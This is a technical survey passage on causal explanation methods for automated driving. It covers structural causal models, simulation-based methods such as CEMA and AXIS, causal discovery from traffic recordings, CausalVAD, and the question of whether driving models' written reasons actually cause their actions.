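In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues give three reasons to avoid structural causal models in traffic. It is hard to include every relevant factor in a model that users can still understand. The model may also become too large to compute with. Because traffic keeps changing, engineers may have to rebuild it repeatedly. They add that earlier work used such models only in simpler systems with a single agent.

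Nashed and colleagues' work is open to this last criticism. They generated explanations for a car on a simulated highway, but treated the other cars as part of the ego vehicle's situation, not as agents with modelled plans of their own. Howard and Kunze (2024), in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction*, try to answer all three objections with a model in which every vehicle has a planner, a controller and a physical body.

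To handle the many factors, they divide the model into modules and hide each module's inner workings from the rest. They take the graph and equations from established knowledge of vehicle motion, control and planning, because driving data may not reveal them. For instance, *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025), which builds on the same architecture, computes a vehicle's acceleration from its mass and the forces on it. This makes the model easier for engineers to read, but someone still has to select the one or two causes that a passenger should hear.

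The size problem comes partly from time. A conventional model needs a new copy of each variable for every time step, so ten seconds of data at 40-millisecond intervals require 250 copies. Howard and Kunze use a variable that looks up its own previous value:

speed now = speed one step ago + acceleration × length of the step

The graph then stays the same size however long the episode lasts, but the computer still has to work through every step and test each possible cause. The extension saves memory but does little to reduce the number of combinations that made Nashed and colleagues' exact search so slow.

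Howard and Kunze's answer to constant change is the strongest of the three. They add sockets, inputs that take their value from another module when one is connected and from a probability distribution when none is. This lets the model connect vehicles as they enter the scene and disconnect them as they leave. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) had already called for models that let engineers add and remove road users. Howard and Kunze prove that the latest version of the model can still describe all the earlier moments correctly, so a crash investigator needs only one model for the whole episode. The proof covers only the past, and predictions still carry the usual risks of extrapolation.

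Howard and Kunze demonstrated the method on only one scene. They took recordings of German motorway traffic and changed one driver's actions to produce a crash, in which a car moved into a lane after another car had begun to brake. When they reran the scene without the lane change, there was no crash. Without the braking, the car that had braked would have hit a different vehicle. They conclude that the merging driver seems more culpable. The method tests each action with the plain but-for test, so if two drivers had each done enough to cause the crash alone, neither would have counted as responsible.

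The extensions show that a structural causal model can represent changing traffic, but not yet that it can explain decisions at a busy junction quickly enough to be useful. Gyevnar and colleagues simulate alternative versions of events instead of using a fixed graph.

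## Finding causes by simulating what else could have happened

Gyevnar and colleagues call their method CEMA, for Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems. It rewinds an episode by a few seconds, runs it forward many times, and compares the runs in which the ego vehicle took the action being explained with those in which it did something else. The method needs a model that can produce plausible continuations from a given moment. Many planners already contain one, because they have to predict what other drivers will do.

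In the experiments, that model came from a planner called IGP2 (Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning), which engineers can inspect step by step. IGP2 estimates each nearby vehicle's destination from its movements so far and predicts up to three paths for it. It then tests sequences of manoeuvres for the ego vehicle against random combinations of those paths and picks the sequence with the highest expected reward.

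Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues presented CEMA's forerunner, XAVI, in *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022). XAVI explains the same planner, IGP2. It turns the record of IGP2's search into a Bayesian network, a graph of probabilities that links other drivers' goals to their paths, those paths to the ego vehicle's manoeuvres, and the manoeuvres to the rewards. If a passenger asks why the car changed lanes instead of going straight, XAVI compares the expected rewards of the two plans and fills in a sentence, for instance that going straight would probably have been slower because the car ahead was about to turn right.

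In two simulated scenarios, these sentences captured some of the causes that IGP2's designers had identified. But XAVI described other drivers only by whole manoeuvres, so it could report that a car "exits right", not that it was slowing down. When choosing which vehicle to mention, it also favoured the one whose predicted path, once taken as given, changed the ego vehicle's probable actions least, so a vehicle with almost no influence could rank near the top. Gyevnar and colleagues wrote that removing each vehicle in turn and planning again would be more robust, but might take too much computing.

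### From a question to a ranking of causes

CEMA works in four steps:

1. Translate the question into a form that a computer can use. This query gives the type of question (why, what or what if), its tense, the vehicle and the action. Gyevnar and colleagues wrote the queries by hand, so their tests leave out the problem of interpreting a passenger's loosely worded question.
2. Roll time back until the action has not yet happened. To find the ego vehicle's goals, CEMA goes back to just before the action. To find the influence of other vehicles, it goes back further, to the start of the ego vehicle's previous action, so that what the others did in the meantime can vary too.
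3. Simulate K alternative futures. Each one samples a destination and a path for every other vehicle. CEMA records whether the ego vehicle took the action (y = 1) or not (y = 0), and how the trip scored on travel time, acceleration, collisions and reaching the destination.
4. Rank the possible causes.

The ranking takes two forms. A teleological explanation gives a goal or purpose, such as "to arrive sooner". For each part of the reward, CEMA calculates:

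difference = mean reward when y = 1 − mean reward when y = 0

The part with the largest difference, positive or negative, becomes the main reason. Comparing seconds of travel time with units of acceleration requires a common scale, so the ranking depends partly on how the engineers score each one.

A mechanistic explanation gives preceding events, such as "because the car ahead slowed". CEMA describes every vehicle by yes-or-no features, such as whether it decelerates, stops, changes lanes or is slower than the ego vehicle. It then fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that predicts from these features whether the action occurs:

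log-odds of the action = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if absent. A large positive weight b means the feature tends to accompany the action. CEMA fits one classifier to the period before the action and another to the period from its start onwards, because the same behaviour can encourage a lane change at one moment and discourage it at another. A program with fixed grammar rules then puts the top causes into English, which avoids the risk that a language model will generate a made-up reason.

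### An illustrative lane change

Suppose the ego vehicle changed lanes behind another car, and CEMA simulates 100 futures from a few seconds earlier. These numbers are invented:

| | Ego vehicle changes lanes | Ego vehicle stays in lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car slows | 55 | 10 | 65 |
| Lead car keeps its speed | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Mean trip time | 20 s | 26 s | |

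The futures with a lane change are 6 seconds shorter on average. If no other part of the reward differs as much, the teleological explanation is "to arrive sooner".

For the mechanistic explanation, the correlation between the lead car slowing and the lane change is:

(55 × 30 − 5 × 10) / √(60 × 40 × 65 × 35) ≈ 0.68

Suppose a car in the opposite lane speeds up in 30 of the 60 futures with a lane change and in 20 of the 40 without one. It speeds up half the time either way, so speeding up has zero correlation with the lane change. CEMA would therefore pick "because the car ahead slowed" as the explanation.

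The classifier's weight is on a different scale from the correlation. If the lead car's slowing is the only feature, an ordinary logistic regression gives it a weight of ln(55 × 30 / (5 × 10)), or about 3.5. With several features, each weight reflects the association that remains after accounting for the other features.

### How people choose among causes

CEMA ranks causes by association because of a theory about how people select causes. In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) tried to explain why people pick out one cause of an event when they know that many things contributed to it. (Lucas also helped design CEMA.) They propose that people imagine other ways the event could have gone and favour the cause that most strongly influenced the outcome across those possibilities.

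The imagined possibilities are a compromise between what usually happens and what actually happened. For each background variable X, the chance of imagining the value x is:

s × (1 if x is what actually happened, otherwise 0) + (1 − s) × P(X = x)

The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how closely people keep to the actual event. In Quillien and Lucas's experiments, 0.73 fitted best.

In one example, Alice draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins if both are coloured. One box holds one green ball and nine black ones, and the other holds four blue balls and six black ones. Alice draws green and blue, and wins. With s = 0.73, people would imagine her drawing green 76% of the time and blue 84% of the time. Across these imagined games, winning correlates more strongly with drawing green (0.75) than with drawing blue (0.58). The theory therefore predicts that people will give more credit to the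 green ball, although Alice needed both.

The experiments support the idea that people care about both probability and what actually happened. In one game, players drew from three urns and needed two coloured balls to win. The chances of drawing a coloured ball from the urns were 5%, 50% and 95%. When a player drew three coloured balls, participants gave the most credit to the 50% urn. When a player won despite drawing a black ball from the 95% urn, participants gave more credit to the 5% urn than to the 50% one. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.99, compared with 0.25 for a version that ignored what actually happened. In a different game, however, a rival model based on whether each cause was necessary and sufficient did slightly better.

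In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues gave 47 students a harder problem about hormones in mice. The theory again predicted the average ratings of causes well, with a correlation of about 0.95, but the correlation fell to 0.73 for individual students. The typical value of s was only about 0.26, and it varied widely between students. A ranking of causes based on average ratings may therefore seem wrong to an individual passenger.

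Quillien and Lucas define a cause's strength as how much the outcome changes on average when one intervenes to change the cause and leaves the background as imagined. This equals the correlation between the cause and the outcome only when the two have no common cause. All their experiments met that condition, but traffic situations often don't.

### Tests on four scenarios

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated scenarios with K = 100. In one, a car cuts in and slows down to turn right, and the ego vehicle changes lanes. In the others, the ego vehicle turns at a crossroads without stopping, enters a roundabout without giving way, and merges into a gap that another driver has left behind a queue. CEMA's causes agreed with the explanations of IGP2's designers, who presumably knew what their planner was responding to. (Gyevnar and colleagues also ran a user study, and published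 the human-written explanations from it as the HEADD dataset.)

At the crossroads, for example, CEMA's explanation was that stopping would have increased the time to the goal, and that a collision was unlikely because the car on the main road had stopped to turn left. A passenger who had just been driven into a junction without stopping would probably care more about the second part.

Gyevnar and colleagues also varied the number of simulations, drawing samples of between 5 and 100 futures, 50 times for each size. The estimates were less certain in the smaller samples, but CEMA still identified the correct causes.

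To test the effect of poor predictions, they made the planner's forecasts progressively vaguer with the formula:

new probability = (p + α) / (1 + dα)

Here p is the original probability of an option and d is the number of options. If IGP2 assigns a 90% probability to one of three routes a driver could take, that probability falls to 77% at the usual setting of α = 0.1. At the most extreme setting, about 32, it falls to 34%, barely above the one-in-three chance of a random guess. The classifier's weights hardly changed as α increased.

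This stability makes sense if the weights reflect how the planner reacts to each behaviour rather than how common the behaviour is. In the lane-change example, making the lead car slow down more often would leave the weight of 3.5 unchanged, as long as the ego vehicle reacted in the same way. But in Quillien and Lucas's theory, people select a cause partly based on its probability. CEMA's weights may therefore describe the planner's reactions better than they predict what a passenger would call the cause.

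CEMA also picked out the same main causes when Gyevnar and colleagues added two lanes to the lane-change scenario and increased the number of vehicles to 20, which gave 180 features. They made sure that the ego vehicle behaved as before, so most of the extra vehicles were irrelevant. The test therefore shows that CEMA can ignore irrelevant vehicles, but not that it can identify causes when 20 drivers are all reacting to one another.

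### Does the correlation show a cause?

CEMA varies many things at once and looks for patterns, so it can confuse features that have a common cause. For example, the junction planner brakes only for the light, but the driver ahead also usually brakes on red. If the light were red in half the simulated futures, the two cars' braking would have a correlation of 0.8. A classifier that also had the light as a feature could attribute the planner's braking to the light, but CEMA's features describe only vehicles. If the light were red in every future, the ego vehicle would brake in all of them, and CEMA would have no differences to analyse.

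IGP2 reduces this problem in one respect by sampling each driver's destination and path independently, so a common cause can't link two vehicles' behaviour. This makes the simulation somewhat less realistic, because two drivers approaching the same red light would not decide independently whether to stop.

Independent sampling doesn't separate the features of a single vehicle. If the lead car is going to turn right, it will slow down, become slower than the ego vehicle, and turn. The ego vehicle may be reacting only to the loss of speed, but all three features will occur with its lane change, and the classifier has to divide the credit among them. Relative speed also depends on the ego vehicle, so if the ego vehicle speeds up after changing lanes, "the other car is slower than us" is partly a result of the lane change.

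In the merging scenario, CEMA listed the stationary car at the front of the queue as a cause. Gyevnar and colleagues reason that if this car had moved, the queue would have moved too, and the other driver could not have left a gap. This is plausible, but a correlation can't confirm it. Simulating the scenario with only the front car's movement changed would test directly whether the ego vehicle still merges.

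The calculation for goals has a similar weakness. Gyevnar and colleagues liken the difference in mean reward to the treatment effect in a randomised trial. But a trial assigns treatments by chance, whereas the ego vehicle in the example changes lanes mainly when the lead car slows. Suppose the trip takes 20 seconds with a lane change, whatever the lead car does. Without one, it takes 32 seconds if the lead car slows and 24 if it doesn't. These figures match the averages in the table, but the lane change saves 12 seconds in one situation and 4 in the other. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the effect of changing lanes in every future:

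0.65 × 12 + 0.35 × 4 = 9.2 seconds

CEMA would report 6. The explanation "to arrive sooner" is still correct in this case, but when two goals are closely matched, an error this large could make CEMA rank the wrong one first.

CEMA answers even "what if" questions by searching its sampled futures, not by intervening. To work out what would have happened if another car had gone straight, it finds a future in which that car did go straight and reports what the ego vehicle did there. That future may differ from the actual event in other ways. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining groups of AI agents, intervenes by replacing one agent's action and letting all the others respond.

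### A language model that runs experiments

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, took up interventions directly. Their system, AXIS, connects a language model to a driving simulator. After reading a description of the episode and the user's question, the language model can request four operations:

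- "add" puts a new vehicle into the scene.
- "remove" takes a vehicle out from the start.
- "whatif" makes a vehicle carry out a chosen manoeuvre at a chosen time.
- "what" looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time.

The simulator makes the change, lets the other vehicles respond, and returns the new movements and the ego vehicle's rewards as text. The language model drafts an explanation and then either requests another simulation or stops. After at most ten rounds, it writes a final answer from everything it has gathered.

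In the cut-in scenario, for instance, DeepSeek-R1 prevented the other car from cutting in, and the ego vehicle stayed in its lane. When the model removed the other car altogether, the ego vehicle again had no need to change lanes. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because only one thing changed each time. The two simulations show that the lane change depended on the other car, but they don't rule out other contributing causes. The model therefore wasn't justified in concluding that the ego vehicle had changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid that car.

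Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Five had normal driving, two had a driver who behaved irrationally, and three had a vehicle hidden from view. They compared five language models with and without access to the simulator. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5, which rated how well each explanation matched an expert's. It also used the explanation to predict the ego vehicle's goal and next action from four options:

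| Language model | Correctness, from 1 to 5 | Goals predicted correctly | Next actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

The figure before each arrow is for the language model alone, and the one after it is for the same model with AXIS. Gyevnár and colleagues report that correctness rose by at least 7.7% for every model, although the published averages for DeepSeek-R1 give a rise of about 7%. They also report that goal prediction improved by at least 23% for four models. These are relative increases, so GPT-4.1's gain of 23.7% is a rise of 14 percentage points. Predictions of the next action improved for two models and got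 worse for three.

The results are encouraging but less solid than they look. The ten scenarios have only 22 questions in total, so GPT-4.1's improvement in goal prediction amounts to three more correct answers. For each question, the researchers also used the judge's own ratings to pick AXIS's best explanation from any round and scored AXIS on that, while the language model alone had one attempt. A car on the road couldn't pick its best explanation this way because it would have no expert answer to compare against.

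Using a language model as judge adds another uncertainty. The judge often gave lower scores to explanations that left out exact times and distances, details many passengers wouldn't want. AXIS's scores for satisfaction, trustworthiness and similar qualities fell for three of the five models, and it is unclear whether people would have agreed. Gyevnár and colleagues call the evidence for this kind of judging preliminary and plan a study with human participants.

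AXIS also depends on the language model to request useful experiments and interpret them correctly. Most of the models mainly requested "remove" and "whatif" experiments. DeepSeek-V3 used these less and had the lowest correctness score. Llama sometimes switched to an unrelated vehicle late in the process and based its next draft explanation on that result alone. An explanation can therefore be wrong even when the intervention behind it is sound, and a passenger who sees only the explanation couldn't tell.

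### Limits of rerunning the scene

Removing one vehicle at a time fails in the same way as the but-for test. If two oncoming cars are each enough to stop the ego vehicle from turning left, neither appears to matter. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) instead starts with an empty road, adds one object at a time, and measures how far the ego vehicle's planned path moves on average. This method identifies both oncoming cars as causes, but it can miss causes that work only in combination, such as a stopped car ahead and a car alongside that prevents the ego vehicle from going around it.

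CEMA and AXIS have so far explained only planners from the IGP2 family, which engineers built to be interpretable. Neural networks are in greater need of explanation. Changing the scene can help explain them too, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez showed by removing objects around a car driven by the learned planner PlanT 2.0. CEMA's method for finding goals is harder to transfer, because an analyst would have to decide what to count as a reward. If a network learned by imitating human drivers, its lane change might shorten the trip even though travel time played no part in the decision.

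All these methods also rely on the simulator to predict how other drivers would react. In the AXIS experiments, IGP2-style planners controlled the simulated vehicles and mostly drove them rationally toward their destinations. A human driver might instead hesitate, speed up to close a gap or fail to notice the ego vehicle. If an investigator asks whether a crash would have happened had the ego vehicle stayed in its lane, the answer may depend on whether the driver behind would have braked. If the simulator's assumption about that driver is wrong, running more simulations with it would not make the answer more accurate.

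## Learning causal relations from driving data

Nobody can write down a complete set of rules for how human drivers react to one another, but many recordings show how they react. Causal discovery methods are meant to infer from such data which variables cause which. If they worked reliably on traffic, engineers wouldn't have to supply the causal graph themselves.

### Why recordings rarely settle the direction of an arrow

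Take again the driver who brakes (L) on 90% of red lights (S) and 10% of green ones, when the light is red half the time. Two opposite models fit recordings of this driver exactly:

Light → braking: P(S = 1) = 0.5, P(L = 1 | S = 1) = 0.9, P(L = 1 | S = 0) = 0.1

Braking → light: P(L = 1) = 0.5, P(S = 1 | L = 1) = 0.9, P(S = 1 | L = 0) = 0.1

The two models differ only in what they imply about interventions. If someone makes the driver brake, the chance of a red light is 0.5 under the upper model and 0.9 under the lower one. A person immediately sees that the lower model is absurd, but nothing in the recordings rules it out.

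A third variable sometimes helps determine which way an arrow points. Suppose pedestrians step out regardless of the light, and the driver brakes for either a pedestrian or a red light. Pedestrians and red lights are then unrelated overall, but they are related among the times the driver brakes, because a driver who brakes on green probably has a pedestrian in front. Two arrows pointing into braking would produce this pattern, but a chain through braking would not. Some discovery methods look for such patterns, assuming that variables that look independent in the data are unconnected in the graph. These methods often can't determine the direction of other arrows.

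Other methods fill the gap with different assumptions:

- **Time order.** One car's speed counts as a cause of another's if its past values improve the prediction of the other car's speed, beyond what that car's own past allows.
- **The shape of the noise.** If y = ax + noise, then y carries traces of the random variation in x, but x carries none of the noise added to y. This reveals the direction, unless the variation in both follows a bell curve.
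- **Curved relationships.** If y is a non-linear function of x plus independent noise, the reverse model usually doesn't fit.

Most of these methods also assume that the data include every confounder. If two drivers brake for a red light that nobody recorded, and the one in front brakes first, a method based on time order may conclude that the front driver caused the other to brake. Geffner, Antoran and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep End-to-end Causal Inference* that observational data cannot test the assumptions behind causal conclusions.

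### Tests on real drivers

In *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour*, Howard and Kunze (2023) tested ten causal discovery methods on a deliberately easy problem. One car follows another, and a third drives independently. When the front driver speeds up or slows down, the driver behind does the same, so the correct graph has a single arrow, from the front car to the one behind. They scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found.

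On simulated traffic, the best methods scored close to 1. On real traffic (50 scenes from Palo Alto and 3,395 from German motorways), the best score was about 0.565. Howard and Kunze call this unacceptable for driving and suggest two main reasons. First, real drivers' reaction times vary, whereas the simulated driver always took half a second to react. Second, a typical real scene lasted 30 seconds or less and contained only a few reactions, compared with 12 in each simulated scene.

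*Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023) replaced the statistics with simulation. For each pair of decisions, such as the front driver braking and the rear driver braking, the method simulates the scene with both, with each one alone, and with neither. If the rear driver would have crashed without braking, but only because the front driver braked, it records the front driver's braking as a cause of the rear driver's. The method scored 0.649 on the motorway scenes, about 0.2 above the best statistical method, which was about 0.2 above random guessing.

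The collision test can't show what a driver wanted, so *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* adds an estimate of each driver's motives at the moment of decision. The method simulates the driver's alternative actions and scores each by how closely its outcome resembles what happened. A regression then finds the weights on following distance, speed, lane changes and collisions that best reproduce those scores. The method uses these weights to plan the driver's actions twice, once in the recorded scene and once in a version where the other car didn't act. If the plans differ enough, it reports a cause, as in "Red overtaking caused green to slow down, as green wishes to prioritise safety".

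This version scored 0.768 on 115 motorway scenes, slightly below the simpler collision test. It can also find a correct causal link for the wrong reason. In one failure, it correctly identified a likely interaction between two vehicles, but did so using simulated plans in which a car veered off the road.

### A lane-change explanation, step by step

Manzour and colleagues let experts rule out some arrows and leave the rest to the data. Their framework predicts whether a nearby car, driven by a human, will move left, move right or stay in its lane. The data are drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways, from which they took 600,000 samples, three-quarters of them for training. It works in five steps:

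1. **Turn measurements into categories.** A gap becomes "very close" or "far", and a time to collision between 0 and 4 seconds becomes "critical". This gives 47 variables, plus the manoeuvre.
2. **Forbid impossible arrows.** The future manoeuvre can't cause the present gap, and dense traffic can't cause the rush hour. A language model helped to review the candidates, but experts made the decisions. They only blocked arrows and never required one.
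3. **Learn the graph and its mechanisms together.** DECI, the method that Geffner and colleagues introduced, estimates a probability for each remaining arrow while training neural networks to predict every variable from its direct causes. It penalises graphs that have many arrows or contain loops. For a small gap and a fast approach, the learned mechanism might give a 72% chance that the time to collision is critical.
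4. **Estimate the effect of changing a feature.** The software package DoWhy uses the graph to find the confounders, and compares probabilities under do(X = x) for different values of x.
5. **Trace the chain backwards.** Starting from the predicted manoeuvre, the framework finds the direct cause that raises its probability most, and then asks what raised the probability of that cause.

Manzour and colleagues illustrate the last step with a car that is about to move left. Setting the time to collision with the car ahead to "critical" raises the model's probability of a left lane change from 0.24 overall to 0.43. Setting the approach speed to "much faster" than the car ahead raises the probability of a critical time to collision from 0.18 to 0.62. The causal chain therefore runs from a much faster approach speed to a critical time to collision to a left lane change. The same calculation can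 be used to explain why a car did not make a particular move. If being in the rightmost lane lowers the probability of a right lane change from 0.28 to 0.08, it is a reason why the car did not move right.

In a real example, the model gave a left lane change a probability of 95% five seconds before the car crossed the lane marking. The causal chain ran from the speed limit to the car's high speed, then its speed relative to a much slower car ahead, the time to collision, and finally the lane change. The slower car also counted against staying in the lane, and traffic ahead on the right counted against moving right.

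The model's average F1 score across the three manoeuvres was about 96% in the last three seconds before the crossing. It fell to 89.3% between three and four seconds before, and to 80.9% between four and five. Part of the accuracy near the crossing comes from recognising lane changes that have already begun. When Manzour and colleagues counted back from the start of sideways movement instead, the score was about 78% even in the final second.

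The estimated effects have the same problem:

| Change | Effect on the probability of a lane change |
|---|---|
| Sideways speed, from centred to moving right | +0.498 |
| Time to collision with the car ahead, from diverging fast to critical | +0.451 |
| Speed relative to the car ahead, from similar to much faster | +0.379 |

Sideways movement is the start of a lane change, so it is hardly a reason for one. Its effect on the manoeuvre fell to between 0.07 and 0.09 in samples from before any sideways movement. Time to collision is also hard to treat as a cause, because it is calculated from the gap and the difference in speed and can't change unless at least one of them does.

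The effects in the table passed three checks. They vanished when a random variable replaced the supposed cause, and they changed by less than 0.01 when the analysts added a random common cause or used only 80% of the data. But adding a random variable is a poor test for a real confounder. A driver who has decided to overtake may speed up and then change lanes, and the drone doesn't record the decision. The speed would then look like a cause of the lane change, even though the decision caused both.

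DECI has been proven to find the true graph given unlimited data, provided that there are no hidden confounders and the relationships have the right mathematical form. Geffner and colleagues say they can't guarantee this for categorical variables, and the lane-change framework makes every variable categorical. In their experiments, violating the assumptions didn't severely reduce DECI's accuracy. But on one artificial dataset that they designed to be difficult, its typical error in estimating an effect was about 2.0, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 when they gave it the true graph. The lane-change graph's structure may therefore depend heavily on the arrows that the experts blocked. Manzour and colleagues say they don't claim to have found definitive real-world causes.

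The lifts are also averages over traffic in general, so every car with a critical time to collision gets the same 0.19, whatever else is happening around it. The lifts therefore belong to the level of interventions in Pearl's scheme, whereas identifying the actual cause of a particular lane change requires counterfactual reasoning.

### Removing confounding inside a driving network

CausalVAD, by Tang and colleagues, uses causal ideas to change how the ego vehicle drives. It modifies VAD, an end-to-end network that keeps separate representations of objects, the map, other road users' movements and the ego vehicle.

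Tang and colleagues begin by drawing a causal graph of the network. Camera images produce an overhead view, the overhead view produces the objects and the map, these produce the forecasts of other road users, and the forecasts and map together produce the plan. They took this graph from the network's design, so they had no arrows to discover. In it they identify three places where confounding can enter:

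- Things that often appear together, such as pedestrians and pushchairs, can lead the network to recognise one by the presence of the other.
- Objects and the map both come from the overhead view, so the network may confuse a reaction to another car with a reaction to the road layout.
- Other cars brake mostly at junctions, so the planner may learn to slow down at empty junctions, or react too slowly to braking elsewhere.

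Backdoor adjustment, the standard remedy, needs data on the confounder, but here nobody has measured it. Tang and colleagues substitute a dictionary of typical contexts. They run a trained VAD over all the training data, collect its internal representations and group similar ones into clusters, which gives 10 typical contexts for objects, 3 for the map and 6 for other road users. They then train a new network that estimates how much of each internal signal it could have predicted from the dictionary, and subtracts some of that part:

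cleaned signal = signal − gate × part predictable from context

The gate is a set of learned numbers between 0 and 1 that limits the subtraction, because context can be a real cause of a decision. For example, a junction is often a good reason to slow down. The subtraction assumes that the causal and contextual parts combine by addition inside the network, so Tang and colleagues call it an approximation of backdoor adjustment, not a proof that they have isolated the causal effect.

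The gains over the small version of VAD are substantial:

| Test | VAD | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human driver's path | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| The same, when turning | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
| Planned paths that collide | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Distance from the human's path with the speed input set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Routes completed successfully in a simulator | 14.18% | 19.42% |

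The first four rows compare plans with recorded driving, which is weak evidence that a network has learned the right causes. The improvement on turns is more informative, because three-quarters of the scenes in the data show driving straight ahead, and a network that had only learned to continue straight would do badly on turns. The speed test is less convincing than it looks, because setting the speed input to zero raised the error about ninefold in both networks, so CausalVAD still relies heavily on that input. In the simulator, CausalVAD improved results only slightly, and a competing model, DriveMoE, succeeded on 48.64% of routes.

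### Does a better driver give better explanations?

Tang and colleagues argue that adding an explanation module to a network that has learned correlations may not be viable. In their example, another vehicle cuts in. The original VAD attends mostly to its own past movement and fails to slow down in time, while CausalVAD attends to the other vehicle and brakes. Senna, a driving model that writes out its reasons, also acts safely, but the reason it gives is low clearance under an overpass where clearance was not a problem.

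The example supports their warning about separate explanation modules, which can produce reasons that had no influence on the driving. But a network that has learned the wrong causes can still have a faithful explanation, as with the one that braked for a brake lamp. If VAD kept going because of its own past speed, "because I was already moving" would be faithful. Making a network drive for better reasons also doesn't explain its decisions. CausalVAD produces no account of them, and the evidence from the cut-in is only an attention map, not a rerun with the other vehicle removed.

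Xiaomi's *DriveFoundry* (2026) instead trains a driving model on annotations of which factors matter to each decision and how the alternatives compare. A vision-language model helps write the annotations, and experts correct them. The annotations record what should matter, but a network trained on them might still respond to other factors.

### Causes in traffic and causes in the car

The graphs from Howard and Kunze's methods and from the lane-change framework describe how traffic behaves. They could help a crash investigator work out why another driver braked, but they don't show why the ego vehicle braked, because its planner may use none of the same variables. If the ego vehicle used the lane-change model to forecast other cars' movements, the chain would help explain the forecast, but the planner might not have used that forecast.

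CausalVAD's graph describes the ego vehicle's own network, but only at the level of its parts. An arrow from the map to the plan means that the map feeds into the plan, but it doesn't identify a junction, or anything else in the scene, as the reason the car braked on a particular occasion.

A causal graph of the ego vehicle's decisions is in one respect easier to obtain than one of traffic. Howard and Kunze used simulation because a car can't experiment on other drivers on a public road. An engineer can, however, experiment freely on the ego vehicle's software by replaying recorded scenes. Any causal arrow between the scene and the plan must then run from the scene to the plan, because the plan can't alter a recording fixed in advance.

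## Reasons that driving models write, and whether they cause the action

A vision-language-action model gives an engineer something else to change in a replay, because it writes a reason before it produces a path. (AXIS, by contrast, has a language model investigate a decision after the event.) The camera images influence both the text and the path, and the text may influence the path too:

images → text

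images → path

text → path (?)

The images are a confounder because they can influence both the text and the planned path. When they contain a red light, the model may write "stop for the red light" and plan a stop, even if the part that plans the stop does not use the sentence. Agreement between the text and the driving is therefore only a correlation. To find out whether the text affects the path, an engineer has to keep the images the same, change the text and see whether the path changes.

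### How the models learn to write reasons

A network learns to write reasons by imitating examples, so its reasons depend largely on who wrote the examples and what they knew. In 2018 Kim, Canny and colleagues released BDD-X, a small dataset of driving videos with explanations written by people. Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they're thinking* describes how the British company Wayve recorded expert drivers explaining their own actions as they drove, for instance that they were slowing down because a car was merging into their lane. Wayve used these comments to train LINGO-1, a model that produces a running commentary on its driving. Later datasets such as DriveLM split the reasoning into linked questions about what is in the scene, what will happen next and what the car should do.

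*Alpamayo-R1* criticises the explanations in these datasets. Some are too vague to imply any action, such as advice to be cautious. Others name causes that would fit almost any action, such as sunny weather or a wide road. Others mention events that had not happened yet, because the annotator had watched the whole clip. A model that imitates these last explanations learns to give reasons the driver could not have had.

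NVIDIA's alternative is a format called the "chain of causation". Each example contains a decision from a fixed list, labels for the causal factors behind it, and a sentence that combines the two. At the junction, the decision might be "stop", the factor "red light", and the sentence "Stop because the light is red". The list excludes "be cautious", and the factors must come from what the cameras had already recorded. People and AI models share the labelling.

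After learning from these examples, the model is trained further with reinforcement learning. A large language model grades its reasoning, and a separate reward favors paths that match the text. NVIDIA reports that this raised the reasoning score by 45% and the consistency between text and path by 37%. The full model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters in simulation.

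The reward for consistency makes the text a better description of the path, but a network could get the reward without using the text to choose the path. It could select a manoeuvre from the images and then write a sentence to match. The training sentences are also an observer's account of why a human driver acted, so the model learns to produce the same kind of account for its own driving, regardless of what caused that driving. Motional (2026), a self-driving car company, has since released nuReasoning, an open dataset of unusual traffic situations for teaching models to reason in this way.

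### Concepts instead of sentences

Motional has also worked with researchers at MIT on the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, which Zewe (2026) describes in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. CW-Net explains a car's behaviour by linking what happens inside its neural planner to concepts that a driver can easily understand. Its developers, who include Eoin Kenny and Julie Shah of MIT and Momchil Tomov of Motional, designed it for existing planners that people can't otherwise inspect.

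*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a case where an explanation would help, in which a car suddenly stops on a clear road in perfect weather and the person inside can't tell whether it has detected a hazard or malfunctioned. The team tried CW-Net on a real self-driving car, and Zewe reports that it helped drivers predict what the car would do in surprising situations.

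Better predictions are useful to a driver, but a concept would improve them even if it only occurred alongside braking and didn't cause it. To show that the concept was a cause, researchers would have to change it inside the network and check whether the car's plan changed.

### Training with and without reasons

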